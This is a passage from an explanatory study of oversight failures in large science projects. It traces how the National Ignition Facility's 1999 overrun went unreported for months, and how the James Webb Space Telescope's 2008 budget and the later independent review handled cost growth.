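| November 1998 | | Project manager says NIF is on cost and schedule |
| December 10, 1998 | Engineer tells the laser director that NIF is $100 million to $400 million over budget and 12 to 18 months late | |
| February 26 and March 4, 1999 | | Laboratory director tells committees of Congress that NIF is on budget and schedule |
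| March 14 | Two dozen senior NIF officials agree with the engineer | |
| March 29 | | Outside reviewers praise NIF's management |
| March 30 | Engineer tells the laser director that NIF needs $300 million and 18 months more | Department's NIF project director asks the engineer about problems and hears few details |
| Mid-April | Laser director tells the laboratory director that costs are "getting harder" to hold, without details | |
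| May | | Quarterly review finds progress satisfactory, including on cost |
| May 24 | Engineer confirms the warnings | |
| June 9 | Laboratory director learns of large cost and schedule problems | |
| June 11 | | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson declares NIF on cost and schedule |
| June 23 | | Department headquarters officials receive a briefing |
| July 29 | | Quarterly review mentions a minor schedule problem |
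| August | | Laboratory's annual self-assessment says NIF is on budget; its monthly report calls cost and schedule "major" problems; Richardson learns of them |
| September 3 | | Department announces the overrun |

Counting from the engineer's warning of December 10 gives the lag at each level.

| Who learned | When | Days after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Laser director | December 10, 1998 | 0 |
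| Laboratory director | June 9, 1999 | 181 |
| Department headquarters | June 23 | 195 |
| Energy Secretary | August | 234 to 264 |
| Congress and the public | September 3 | 267 |

The lag would be about a year or slightly more if measured from the threat list. But the list recorded only a possible overrun, while the engineer was forecasting one, so December is probably the fairer starting date.

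About two-thirds of the 267 days passed before the laboratory's director had the full story. The director then took two weeks to inform the department, where at least another 39 days passed before the news reached Richardson. In September Richardson blamed the laboratory and the university for "late reporting," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. Admits Laser Program Has Major Flaws*. The criticism was fair but incomplete, because Richardson's own headquarters staff had also held back the news, as AIP's *Department of Energy Announces Plan to Get Ignition Facility Back on Track* (2000) points out.

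Richardson's remarks on June 11, at the dedication of the laser's target chamber, surprised laboratory officials. The laboratory's director had learned of the overrun two days earlier, and other senior managers had heard the day before. Many of the department's own staff also knew the project had problems. Richardson was relying on assurances from project officials, according to *NIF Facing Cost Increase* (1999), a fusion newsletter item.

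Informants told some congressional offices about the problems shortly before the official announcement. Michael Campbell, the laser director, resigned on August 27 after allegations that he had used the title "doctor" without having a doctorate. In the days that followed, faxes and e-mails to Congress and the department alleged that NIF was late and over budget. On September 2 Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group opposed to the project, published similar claims from laboratory employees. *Livermore Lab Megalaser* (Tri-Valley CAREs, 1999) put the overrun at $300 million and the delay at a year. The engineer had given Campbell the same cost figure in March.

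### Why the progress reports stayed favorable

The laboratory wrote monthly and quarterly progress reports, which the department's staff at the site reviewed and approved. The reports tracked construction and research milestones, using criteria that the laboratory and the department had agreed on. They did not show how meeting or missing one milestone would affect later milestones, the budget or the overall schedule. The laboratory was supposed to update its estimate of the total cost in each report, but the department did not enforce this rule. GAO thought that enforcing it could have revealed the trouble months earlier.

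Milestones were a particularly poor guide here because they tracked completed work, and the most expensive mistake was in the plan for a later stage. Construction of the building was on schedule, but it was hard to assemble the beamlines, the structures that hold the laser's optics, and keep them extremely clean inside. The laboratory had planned to insert some of the optics while ordinary construction continued elsewhere in the building. *DOE Panel Reviewing NIF* (1999) reports that by late 1999 the laboratory's managers had conceded that this method was unlikely to succeed and proposed bringing in industrial contractors.

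Responsibility for reporting was also split between two managers. One ran the construction project, and the other ran the fusion research on which the laser depended. They had different milestones and filed separate reports, and nobody at the laboratory or the department assessed how a delay in the research would affect the project. The construction manager had never run a large project and was three management levels below the laboratory's director.

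These arrangements made some problems hard to see, but senior managers knew about the overrun. GAO found that the laboratory played down potential problems in its reports, hoping to solve them quickly. Many managers who knew of serious trouble said they were not in a position to report it outside the laboratory.

The laser director said the findings had to be "validated" before they went to the laboratory's director, the university or the department. This explanation has some merit, because the engineer's first range, from $100 million to $400 million, was wide, and a premature figure could have damaged the project needlessly. The university's review committee reported long arguments inside the project about whether the findings were right and what to do about them. The committee also credited Campbell with starting the internal review that uncovered the problem, according to *University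 Completes Review of NIF Delays* (1999).

But two dozen senior officials had accepted the findings by mid-March, and the laser director still did not report them. The engineer confirmed them on May 24, and the laboratory's director learned of them 16 days later. The extra checking did not make the forecast accurate. In September 1999 the department announced an overrun of up to $350 million, which was within the engineer's original range, and a year later the project's estimated cost had risen by about $1 billion. Reporting the original range in December, marked as preliminary, would have given the department better information than it received in the next six months.

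One sign of trouble reached Congress on time, in the department's budget request for fiscal year 2000. Rowberg (2001) notes in *The National Ignition Facility*, a study for Congress's research service, that the request kept the total cost unchanged only because a cut in contingency offset higher estimates for design and construction. Contingency had fallen from 12.6% of the estimated cost to 7.6%, with more than half the work still to do. The drop was in the detailed project description, where a budget analyst could have found it, but there is no sign that anyone in Congress acted on it. The department had cited the Super Collider's mostly unspent contingency as evidence that the project was healthy, and the shrinking contingency here was a fairly clear warning.

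### Suspicions inside the department

GAO's interviews suggest that some department officials saw signs of trouble before the announcement, although a senior official told the *Los Angeles Times* afterward, "We didn't have a clue." In December 1998 the department's Office of Field Management, which prepared status reports on large projects for senior officials, raised concerns about NIF's cost and schedule with the headquarters managers responsible for it, who took no action. From January to May 1999 department staff at the site suspected trouble, but the laboratory told them that it could solve the problems. The staff kept approving reports of satisfactory progress until June.

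The same staff could have demanded more information in the reports or alerted senior officials, but they did neither. In June the Office of Field Management proposed a plan for tracking the project's risks and pending decisions. The department abolished the office that month in a reorganization, and nobody took up the plan.

Only four of the department's technical employees at the site and one senior manager at headquarters oversaw NIF, and all five had other duties. None were skilled in running large projects, and the four at the site were not laser experts. The department's manager at the site reported to the Office of Science, though another office, Defense Programs, was paying for the laser. Laboratory officials said they did not really know whom they answered to from day to day.

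In the mid-1990s, after outside reviewers accused the department of micromanagement, it also stopped looking for problems itself and relied on contractors to identify them. But reporting problems could lower the fee of the laboratory's contractor, the university, because the fee depended partly on performance scores. The laboratory supplied a self-assessment for those scores. As late as August 1999, it rated its laser directorate "outstanding," which contributed to an overall score of "excellent" from the department.

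### The outside review of March 1999

Congress had asked the department to hire outside reviewers for its large projects, and in early 1999 an engineering contractor, Lockwood Greene Technologies, examined NIF. Its report of March 29 found no significant problems with cost, schedule or technology, and called NIF "by far the best managed" government project the firm had reviewed. Two dozen of the project's senior officials had agreed fifteen days earlier that NIF could not meet its budget or schedule.

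The reviewers had little chance of discovering this. GAO found four restrictions on their work:

- The department set strict time limits, which ruled out a detailed review.
- It told the firm not to examine the supporting research. That research accounted for nearly half of the combined cost and included much of the technical risk.
- More than two dozen senior managers knew of the growing problems, but the project did not share them with the reviewers.
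- The department's office at Livermore urged headquarters to discourage the firm from making a second visit.

A department manager and the laboratory's NIF project manager, whose work the firm was reviewing, then edited the firm's draft before it went to Congress. Some of their suggestions played down how much research remained unresolved and the risks it posed to cost and schedule. These changes went beyond the check for factual errors that agencies often make, and they weakened a warning to the project's funder.

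In its reply to GAO, the department said the review took place before anyone had identified the cost and schedule problems. GAO answered that the laboratory's managers knew of them before the firm's visits. The engineer had briefed the laser director in December, which supports GAO's account. Even if the department was unaware of the December findings, it had still imposed the time limits and kept the research out of the review.

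The firm could have qualified its praise by saying that, with little time and no access to the research, it could not judge the whole project. GAO does not report whether the firm asked for more access, so it is hard to say how much blame the firm deserves.

### The advisory council

In 1996 the laboratory set up its own group of outside experts, the NIF Council. The laser director chose the council's members, wrote its charter, received its reports and answered them personally. Some members told GAO they were "friendly advisers" rather than independent overseers.

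The council gave useful technical advice, but its members did not know about the cost and schedule problems for many months. Its charter also asked for advice on management, but the council put little effort into this. Once it had the facts, it was blunt, concluding in October 1999, a month after the announcement, that the original cost and schedule were "unrealistic." In November a technical subgroup warned that the laboratory did not yet have a solution for the damage the laser's beams would do to its lenses.

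The council's main weakness was probably its dependence on the laser director rather than a lack of expertise. Its members learned about the project from the director they were advising, and they would have reported any trouble they found to the same director, who already knew about it.

### What a clean review is worth

Richardson said in September 1999 that NIF had been through seven scientific reviews and four management reviews, and that none had identified the problems. A funder might reasonably have been reassured by these reviews, though how much they should reassure depends on how likely each reviewer was to find problems if there were any.

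Suppose that 40 of every 100 projects like NIF are in serious trouble, and that reviewers never raise a false alarm. These assumptions are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for NIF.

- A reviewer who catches 80% of trouble will find 32 of the 40 troubled projects and miss 8. The 60 sound projects also get clean reports, so 8 of the 68 clean reports are wrong. The chance of trouble after a clean report is 8 ÷ 68, or about 12%.
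- A reviewer who catches 20% will find 8 troubled projects and miss 32. Now 32 of the 92 clean reports are wrong, and the chance of trouble is 32 ÷ 92, or about 35%.

The general formula, where *p* is the chance of trouble before the review and *c* is the share of trouble that the reviewer catches, is:

chance of trouble after a clean report = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

A clean report from the thorough review lowers the estimated risk from 40% to 12%, while one from the weak review hardly changes it. If the project's staff can hide all trouble from the reviewer, *c* is zero and a clean report leaves the estimate at 40%. The March 1999 review was probably closer to the weak case, given what the reviewers could not see. But Congress received a report by an outside firm, with nothing to show that the project manager had edited it. A reader who thought the review was thorough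 would have put the risk at about a third of its real level.

Repeating a weak review helps only if each reviewer has a separate chance of finding the problem. If eleven reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of catching trouble, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8^11, or about 9%. Eleven clean reports would then lower the risk of trouble from 40% to about 5%. But if all eleven rely on the same managers for information, and the managers tell none of them, the first clean report lowers the risk to 35% and the other ten leave it there.

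NIF's reviews were somewhere between these cases. Some took place before anyone had recorded a problem, and they covered different subjects. Still, the number of reviews is not very informative without details of what each reviewer could examine.

### Later costs and the replies

In September 1999 a congressional conference committee told the department to produce a new cost estimate and schedule by June 1, 2000, or prepare to end the project. The department sent interim figures on that date and a full baseline in September 2000.

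| Estimate | Construction project | Including supporting work | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline, 1995 | $1.07 billion | $2.07 billion | 2002 |
| Revised baseline, 1997 | $1.20 billion | $2.24 billion | 2004 |
| Interim report, June 2000 | $2.12 billion | $3.26 billion | 2008 |
| New baseline, September 2000 | $2.25 billion | $3.45 billion | 2008 |
| GAO, June 2001 | $2.25 billion | $4.18 billion | 2008 |

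GAO's total is higher mainly because it includes the cost of designing and making the laser's targets, and of work at other laboratories. The department said target development was weapons research and belonged in another budget. GAO answered that the laser could not operate without targets. The Super Collider's auditors had similarly objected to leaving out necessary costs.

Part of the increase came from how the department chose to pay for the laser. In May 2000 the laboratory estimated that it could finish by 2006 for $1.95 billion if it received large funding increases immediately. Its director warned that this would hurt other weapons work, and the department settled on a slower, more expensive plan, according to Rowberg.

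Bruce Tarter, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said at the time of the announcement that the laboratory shared Richardson's concerns. In the laboratory's *LLNL Statement on Interim SEAB/NIF Report*, he later replied to the Energy Secretary's task force, promising corrective action and welcoming its finding that no technical or managerial obstacle would prevent completion. The task force had also written that "no one gets a passing grade" on NIF's management. It was less interested than GAO in the history, and its chairman, John McTague, said that he was not interested "in who knew what when."

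### The reforms

Richardson withheld at least $2 million of the university's $5.6 million performance fee. The department used the money to hire an outside project management expert. It also created a headquarters office for NIF, assigned six full-time staff to the site and had its site manager report directly to the office that paid for the laser. The laboratory appointed a chief engineer and a new project manager with experience of large projects, and gave an associate director responsibility for NIF. The university declined to give the laboratory's director a raise.

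Congress also tightened its control of the money. It provided $199.1 million for NIF in fiscal year 2001 but released only $130 million at first. To get the rest, the department had to certify, among other things, that the project was on budget and on schedule.

Reporting and outside review improved more slowly. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2001) found that the same people were overseeing the project as in 1999, and that the laboratory's monthly reports still did not summarize technical risks or cover about $700 million of supporting research. The department had presented a cost review from August 2000 as independent, but the reviewers and a department official told GAO that it was not. GAO later recorded that the department did not arrange reviews by outsiders with no responsibility for NIF until 2003 and 2004.

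The laboratory replaced the NIF Council with a committee that reported to the laboratory's director as well as the laser director, so the laser director could no longer be the only person to receive the experts' findings. The laboratory's director would forward each report to the department. However, the laboratory still controlled the appointments and would only "invite" the department to take part in them.

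Construction ended in March 2009, about six months after the end of fiscal year 2008, at a cost of $3.5 billion, close to the new baseline. But GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) found that the department's nuclear weapons agency had postponed some tasks needed for the first ignition attempt, such as installing concrete doors to shield staff from radiation, and moved them from the construction project to a separate program. That program's cost rose from $1.6 billion to more than $2 billion, and it ended in 2012 without ignition. NIF first achieved ignition in December 2022.

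In 2005 a group of outside scientists advised the laboratory to set up a standing committee of external experts on ignition. The committee first met in December 2009. It took direction from the laboratory's director and reported there, not to the agency funding the work. GAO warned that the committee's members might therefore not feel able to give fully candid advice.

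## The James Webb Space Telescope and the 2010 review

Reports to NASA headquarters rated the James Webb Space Telescope's cost "red" in most quarters from 2008 to 2010, whereas NIF's managers had kept their bad news inside the laboratory for six months. But officials at headquarters thought the contractor was overspending, and they kept adding small sums to a budget that had never been large enough to build the telescope.

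Webb is the successor to the Hubble Space Telescope. It collects infrared light with a mirror 6.5 meters across, made of 18 segments and folded for launch. A sunshield the size of a tennis court keeps the telescope cold. Webb works about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth and was not designed for astronauts to repair, so NASA had to find any serious fault before launch. The Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland ran the project, and Northrop Grumman was the main contractor.

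The telescope's estimated cost rose for years before NASA committed to building it. A 2001 survey of astronomers' priorities ranked it first among large space missions and put its cost at $1 billion, according to *The Next Great Observatory* (2011), a House Science Committee briefing paper. The estimate was $2.5 billion by 2002 and $4.5 billion by 2005.

In April 2006, a review team appointed by NASA found the technical plans sound but warned that the reserve was too small and would arrive too late. The project held about 19% in reserve, while the team thought such a complex project needed 25% to 30%, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012). The team advised NASA to correct this before formally approving the project.

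### The decision of July 2008

NASA calls that approval confirmation. A project can spend years developing technology without a firm price before confirmation commits NASA to a total cost and a launch date. Ballhaus and colleagues, the panel that reviewed Webb in 2010, traced the telescope's recent troubles to the confirmation review of July 2008 and to how NASA ran the project afterward.

The budget that the project presented in 2008 matched the president's budget request from that February, so it reflected the money NASA expected to receive rather than a current estimate of the work. The project had not done a full bottom-up estimate with its main contractor, in which each team estimates the cost of its remaining tasks and the results are added up, since 2002. The budget left out problems the project had already recorded, and it did not account for Goddard and the contractors' record of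 getting less work done for the money than planned. Spending in fiscal year 2008 came to nearly $70 million more than the project had projected at the review, which took place when at least three-quarters of that year was over.

NASA's program management council, the senior officials who approved the budget, noticed part of the problem. It thought the reserves were thin and the testing budget optimistic, so it moved the launch from June 2013 to June 2014 and added reserve money in later years. NASA's managers then believed they had a 70% chance of launching in June 2014 for nearly $5 billion. The panel concluded that the project never had a chance of meeting that schedule or budget.

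The table shows the budget as the council approved it, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 439 | 429 | 365 | 304 | 260 |
| Project's own budget | 376 | 313 | 191 | 156 | 135 |
| Difference, available as reserve | 63 | 116 | 174 | 148 | 125 |
| Reserve as a share of the project's budget | 17% | 37% | 91% | 95% | 93% |

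Goddard's rules required a reserve of 25% every year, and only 2009 falls short of that. The reserve for 2011 looks very large mainly because the project's own budget was too low. With the total fixed at $365 million, the more the project underestimates its work, the larger its reserve appears.

The panel's other figures give an idea of the real reserve. It added the known threats and a 25% reserve to the project's budget, and found that the baseline for 2011 was then $18 million too small. Assuming that the 25% covered the threats as well as the planned work, the calculation is:

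- Budget with threats and reserve: $365 million + $18 million = $383 million.
- The same budget without the reserve: $383 million ÷ 1.25 = about $306 million.
- Reserve left in the approved baseline: $365 million − $306 million = $59 million, or about 19%.

Even 19% is generous, because it is based on the project's own figures for the planned work. In those figures, annual costs fell by 58% by 2011, although spending on space projects usually keeps rising after the preliminary design. Congress eventually provided $515 million for 2011, but the panel thought the project needed $710 million by then.

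The timing of the reserves was also poor. The panel's adjusted budget exceeded the baseline by $341 million over the years to launch, and $214 million of that fell in 2008, 2009 and 2010. In *Statement of Garth Illingworth at House Hearing* (2011), Illingworth, a panel member and astronomer who had long supported the telescope, explained why the council had not put more money into those years. Michael Griffin, then NASA's Administrator, had required by 2006 that major projects carry proper reserves, but the science directorate had not built them into Webb's budget. By July 2008 the existing budget request limited what NASA could change in the near term.

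### The independent estimate

NASA also had its own higher estimate, which its Independent Program Assessment Office, a group of professional cost estimators at the Langley Research Center, had prepared for the confirmation review at a 70% confidence level. It was about $0.5 billion above the budget that the council approved, according to Ballhaus and colleagues. In their year-by-year comparison, which leaves out operating costs, the gap is $643 million. They do not explain the difference between the two figures.

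The estimators did this work for Webb's standing review board, the outside group that advised the council. The board could ignore the estimate, and its chair, who was not a government employee, alone decided what it would recommend. The board recommended a budget about $0.5 billion below the estimate, and the council approved a similar budget.

The board in effect overruled the estimators. The panel did not record the chair's reasons or say how closely the council had examined the higher figure. The Super Collider officials who rejected the independent estimate were responsible for the budget, but Webb's board was only advisory. As a result, nobody accountable for NASA's money had to explain why the agency's own estimators were wrong.

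NASA's managers thought the approved budget gave them a 70% chance of success, while their own estimators thought a 70% chance would require at least $0.5 billion more. The discrepancy should have prompted questions. But adopting the higher estimate would have solved only part of the problem, because it implied a total of about $5.5 billion to $5.6 billion, and two years later the panel expected the telescope to cost $6.5 billion.

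NASA obtained two independent estimates in 2008, one from inside the agency and one from outside, and updated neither over the next two years. The panel found this surprising given the project's budget troubles.

### How deferring work hid the cost

Because it lacked enough reserve, the project stayed within each year's budget by postponing work. Before confirmation, it planned work for every available dollar and moved less urgent tasks to the following year when something went wrong. That can be reasonable while engineers are still developing new technology, but the project kept doing it after confirmation, when NASA had committed to a total cost and a launch date.

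Postponed work usually costs more because other work depends on it. If one component is late, the teams that need it may have to wait, change their plans or do tasks in an inefficient order. Ballhaus and colleagues estimated that postponing work typically doubles or triples its cost. This is a rule of thumb from experienced project managers, not a measurement of Webb's own costs.

For example, suppose a repair costs $20 million in a year with no reserve. The project pays for it by postponing $20 million of other work, which then costs $40 million the next year. If that year has no reserve either, the project must postpone $40 million of work, which costs $80 million the year after. The project has met its budget in both of the first two years, but a $20 million shortfall has grown to $80 million.

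In 2008 the project had to defer $50 million to $70 million of work until 2009. At double or triple the price, that work would cost $100 million to $210 million, but the whole reserve for 2009 was $63 million.

The project did not conceal the practice. Managers at NASA's agency level and in its Astrophysics Division, which funded Webb, knew about it and tacitly allowed it. The panel thought the regular monthly reports should have made the effect on total cost and launch date clear.

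The division had a reason to tolerate the delays. Webb took about 40% of its budget, and in the most expensive years a 25% reserve could tie up $100 million or more, enough for a small mission. The division's director saw balancing many scientific programs as part of the job. The panel accepted this but thought the division should have moved money from other programs or insisted on a new baseline. If it lacked the authority to move the money, it should have told senior managers in writing that its budget could not cover all its projects.

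Postponing work also made Webb harder to build. The project concentrated on the mirrors and other difficult technology, and left for later the spacecraft, the part that supplies power, propulsion and communications. Tackling the riskiest technology first was sensible, but the spacecraft would then have to fit around finished parts, which the panel expected to add cost and delay.

### Threats, liens and the $90 million surprise

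Webb's accounting made known problems hard to see in the budget. When engineers found a problem that might cost money or time, the project recorded it as a threat and estimated the cost. The project budgeted no money for a threat until managers judged it certain to happen. The threat then became a lien, a claim on the budget, and the project could spend money on it.

A budget that includes only liens leaves out costs that are likely but not yet certain. Suppose a project has ten independent threats, each with a 40% chance of costing $10 million. The expected cost is 10 × $10 million × 0.4 = $40 million, and the chance that none of the threats happens is 0.6^10, or less than 1%, but the budget includes nothing for them.

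Northrop Grumman estimated the likelihood of each of its threats and used those estimates to calculate expected costs. Goddard did not do this for the module it managed itself, which holds the telescope's scientific instruments. The panel also found it unclear when a threat should become a lien. As a result, people could easily misunderstand how much money the project had.

Shortly after the 2008 confirmation, officials in NASA's science directorate complained that Northrop Grumman had surprised them with a $90 million overrun. Ballhaus and colleagues found that the project team already knew about the problems behind the overrun. The problems were on the list of threats, and the team had asked the company for a formal proposal to deal with them. The proposal surprised the officials because the team had left the threats out of its budget and had not clearly told the directorate about them.

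If the budget had included the threats, the only surprise would have been the difference between the company's price and the project's own estimate. Northrop Grumman had also presented its threats at monthly meetings with NASA, but the project's managers did not seem to recognize how important the list was. The information therefore reached Goddard but went no further. The panel did not accuse anyone of deliberately hiding it, but the effect on headquarters was much the same as if someone had.

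### The "red" ratings

Headquarters received regular warnings about cost. Quarterly reports rated Webb's cost "red" in seven of nine quarters after confirmation, and the first red ratings appeared within weeks of the July 2008 decision.

Senior officials were not alarmed at first because they knew that reserves were low in the early years, and they expected some trouble. Later they blamed the contractor. According to Ballhaus and colleagues, headquarters routinely heard that the project was in trouble and Northrop Grumman was "out of control." Officials therefore thought that the budget was sound and the contractor was failing to keep to it.

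NASA had information suggesting that Northrop Grumman was not the main problem. Costs had grown by about 55% on the work NASA managed itself and about 45% at the company. If the company had been the main problem, NASA's own work should have stayed much closer to budget. The panel considered the company's financial performance typical for NASA projects. Goddard had rated the company "Very Good" overall when deciding its performance fees, although it gave lower marks for cost after 2008.

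NASA may have missed the comparison partly because it did not require earned value figures for work its own centers managed. It had them for Northrop Grumman, whose cost performance index was consistently about 0.8. At that rate, work budgeted at $100 million costs $125 million. The existing trend alone would have used up a 25% reserve and left nothing for new problems.

Because officials misread the ratings, they chose the wrong remedy. In 2009 and early 2010 they worked with the White House budget office and Congress to add money, but they calculated the amounts from the flawed baseline. By the time the money arrived, threats had turned into liens that used it up, and new threats had appeared. The science directorate told the panel that it had given the project everything it asked for, while the project's managers said they had never had enough.

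Headquarters could see from a color rating that something was wrong, but not how large the problem was or what had caused it. Officials could reasonably have taken the first red rating for a temporary shortage. But by the third or fourth, after they had added money, they had good reason to question the baseline.

The finding that headquarters misunderstood the ratings depends partly on interviews with the people responsible, who would rather have seemed mistaken than negligent. But their actions fit the finding fairly well, since anyone who understood the real shortfall would have known that such small additions could not close it. The Astrophysics Division did, however, overrule the warning from deferred work. Managers knew the project was postponing work, and the panel wrote that the division had "accepted the consequence of continued cost and schedule growth."

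### "Over reporting and under reviewing"

Webb's managers sent monthly and quarterly reports to Goddard, the science directorate and the agency's leaders. None of these recipients had analysts whose job was to check the figures independently, so more reports would not have helped. Ballhaus and colleagues called this "over reporting and under reviewing."

NASA once had an office that did this kind of analysis and reported to the Administrator, but it had been gone for more than ten years. Some people at NASA thought the standing review board had taken over the job, but the board was advisory and met only at milestones, so it could not follow the project from month to month.

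It was also unclear whether Goddard was responsible for checking. NASA's policy gave headquarters authority over the project, and Goddard's managers took this to mean that oversight belonged to the science directorate, which lacked Goddard's expertise in building spacecraft. Similarly, neither of two offices had taken responsibility for reviewing the Super Collider's accounts.

Casani (2010), the panel's chair, wrote to NASA's Administrator that the analysts at headquarters still lacked the necessary skill and authority, and that poor management had therefore gone unquestioned for too long. Casani told reporters that the overrun had two root causes: the project had presented a budget that omitted known costs, and headquarters had not spotted the error, according to CBS News' *NASA Management Blamed for Space Telescope Cost Overrun*.

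### What Congress knew, and the letter of June 2010

Congress first saw the trouble in a series of requests for more money. By late 2009, its appropriations committees had approved $95 million in adjustments for Webb over six months. They complained about the overruns and the timing of the reserves, and refused to consider more changes until NASA explained the causes, according to AIP's *Independent Review Panel Lauds Technical Performance, Faults Management* (2010).

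NASA's explanation did not satisfy Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that set the agency's budget. On June 29, 2010, she wrote to NASA Administrator Charles Bolden asking for a comprehensive review led by "experts from outside of NASA." The review was to explain the cost growth, examine the plans for finishing and testing the telescope, look for ways to limit further increases, and find the lowest cost and earliest date for launch. Mikulski represented Maryland, where Goddard is, and strongly supported the telescope.

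NASA formally told Congress on October 28, 2010 that it expected Webb to exceed its baseline by more than the legal limits on cost growth and delay, according to the House Science Committee. The project knew by July 2008 of threats that its budget did not include, so the reporting lag was about 27 months. The lag was about 17 months if Congress is considered to have known of the problem when it complained in late 2009, but Congress did not yet know how large the overrun would be.

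NASA sent the notice six days after the panel briefed headquarters on its findings. Until then, the agency had not concluded from the red ratings that a breach was coming.

Astronomers were also relying on NASA's assurances. In August 2010 a committee planning the next decade of research published its priorities on the assumption that Webb would launch by the middle of the decade. Its first choice for a large mission, a wide-field infrared telescope, then had to wait for Webb. Roger Blandford, the committee's chair, told SpaceNews that Webb's overrun would severely affect even the existing program.

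### How the panel worked

The panel worked for just under ten weeks, from its first meeting on August 23, 2010, to the delivery of its final report on October 29. It spent about four of those weeks gathering facts. According to AIP, it conducted 66 interviews. Interviewees included NASA officials, contractors, scientists, White House budget staff and a senior member of Mikulski's subcommittee staff. It also studied project data and earlier reviews, and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, provided technical and cost analysis.

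The panel did not have enough time for a full independent estimate, so it compared several approximate ones. These estimates cover the telescope's whole life, including five years of operation.

| Method | How it worked | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Goddard's estimate | Figures from the project and Northrop Grumman, evaluated by Goddard, with 25% reserves | $6.0 billion |
| Adjusted project budget | The project's spring 2010 budget plus threats, liens, deferred work and larger reserves | $6.2 billion |
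| Cost performance | The first two estimates, adjusted for an index of 0.8 | $6.5 billion to $7.3 billion |
| Past missions | Cost growth on 20 earlier NASA science missions | $6.5 billion to $6.8 billion |
| Complexity | Costs of missions of similar complexity | $6 billion to $7 billion |

The cost performance adjustment uses the same method as the tunnel example. NASA had spent about $3.0 billion, Goddard expected to need another $2.4 billion, and operations would cost about $0.6 billion. Dividing the $2.4 billion by 0.8 gives $3.0 billion, which raises the total from $6.0 billion to $6.6 billion.

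The panel estimated a cost of $6.2 billion to $6.8 billion and used $6.5 billion as its main figure, with launch in September 2015 at the earliest. NASA's latest budget request had assumed $5.1 billion and a launch in June 2014. The panel described $6.5 billion as its judgment of the minimum cost. That figure depended on NASA finding about $250 million more in each of 2011 and 2012. The panel warned that unlikely but serious problems, such as a structural failure in testing, could add a year and about $300 million.

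The project had also told the panel that if each year's funding were capped, the launch would slip to 2017, 2018 or even later. This estimate appeared in an appendix, while press coverage focused on the 2015 date and the extra $1.5 billion.

### What the panel recommended

Most of the panel's 22 recommendations were about money and responsibility. It advised NASA to prepare a new bottom-up estimate with realistic allowances for threats, and to check it against a new independent estimate. The panel said the new budget should have an 80% chance of being sufficient and include a 25% reserve every year. It also advised NASA to pay in 2011 for all the deferred work, so that the cost of that work would stop growing.

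The panel wanted a separate headquarters office for Webb, so that the project would no longer compete for attention within the Astrophysics Division. It recommended that Goddard's director be responsible for carrying out the project and that the agency's independent estimators report directly to the management council. Under the 2008 arrangement, the estimators' figure had gone through the board.

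To improve communication, the panel wanted a senior Goddard manager to work at Northrop Grumman and executives from both organizations to meet every month or two. It also wanted a stronger independent voice for the scientists, who seemed to have taken little part in the project's difficult decisions.

### How independent was the panel?

Mikulski had asked for leaders from outside NASA, but NASA's Associate Administrator convened the panel and set its task. Nearly all its members had connections to the agency or the telescope.

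| Member | Position in 2010 | Connection to NASA or Webb |
|---|---|---|
| John Casani, chair | Special assistant to the director, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Managed three major NASA missions; also chaired a 2010 review of Webb's test plans |
| William Ballhaus | Retired head of the Aerospace Corporation | Former director of NASA's Ames center |
| Steven Dorfman | Retired vice chairman of Hughes Electronics | Had served on NASA advisory committees |
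| David Gallagher | Deputy director for astronomy and physics, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Had managed NASA's Spitzer telescope project |
| Garth Illingworth | Astronomer, University of California | Helped develop the original concept for Webb; chaired an advisory council on its science operations |
| John Klineberg | Former head of Swales Aerospace | Former director of Goddard |
| David Schurr | Deputy director of a division in NASA's science directorate | Former NASA comptroller |

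Schurr worked in the directorate that the panel was examining. Two other members worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA center that was helping to supply one of Webb's instruments. The panel twice interviewed Chris Scolese, the Associate Administrator, whose office had appointed it. It also endorsed the test-plan review that Casani had led.

The panel members' ties to NASA do not seem to have softened their criticism of the agency. The panel blamed both Goddard and headquarters, rejected the popular explanation that the contractor was at fault, and published figures showing that the approved budget could not have worked. Members who had run NASA centers and missions also knew which documents to ask for. The outside firm that reviewed NIF in March 1999 was more formally independent, but the panel had much better access.

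The panel was less independent in its forecast. Its two main estimates, Goddard's and the adjusted project budget, both started from the project's own figures, although the panel knew that the project tended to underestimate costs. The panel did not ask whether NASA should cancel the telescope, which is not surprising, since Mikulski had asked how to finish it and several members had spent their careers on similar missions.

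The panel also concentrated on the period after July 2008. Illingworth later said that there was too little time to examine earlier events, but that earlier decisions in the science directorate had played a significant role. This left out important history. The April 2006 review had warned NASA in writing about the size and timing of the reserves, and two years later the council approved a baseline with much the same weakness. NASA therefore knew more about the problem in 2008 than the panel's account suggests, although the missing threats made the problem worse than the earlier reviewers could have known.

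### NASA's response

Bolden accepted the findings on November 10, 2010, and put Richard Howard, the agency's deputy chief technologist, in charge of a new Webb office at headquarters. But two days later he told reporters there was no reason to change the funding or schedule before seeing how the new management worked, according to SpaceNews. The panel had said new management and additional money had to go together, and that any delay in 2011 would raise the final cost.

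*James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Program Status and Replan* (Howard, July 2011) reported that NASA agreed with all 22 recommendations and had completed 17. NASA had replaced Webb's senior managers at Goddard and headquarters. The project now reported to Goddard's director, and the new headquarters office reported every week to the Associate Administrator. Four other recommendations were in progress or included in the new plan. The remaining one, to pay for all the deferred work in 2011, was marked "NOT DONE".

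Some of the recommendations that Howard counted as done had been only partly carried out. The panel had asked for a new independent cost estimate, and Howard counted this as done because the standing review board had reviewed a cost and schedule analysis led by the project. Other groups did check the new plan with their own models. The panel had also recommended giving the independent estimators more responsibility. Howard marked this as done too, but in December Illingworth testified that NASA did not seem to have rebuilt that office's former abilities. Part of the difficulty was finding experienced people to run it.

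The new plan, which NASA approved in September 2011, put Webb's total cost at $8.835 billion and its launch in October 2018. The project had received $515 million for 2011 and would receive about $530 million for 2012, about $305 million less over the two years than the panel had called for. Illingworth said this shortfall explained why the cost and launch date had moved so far beyond the panel's estimate.

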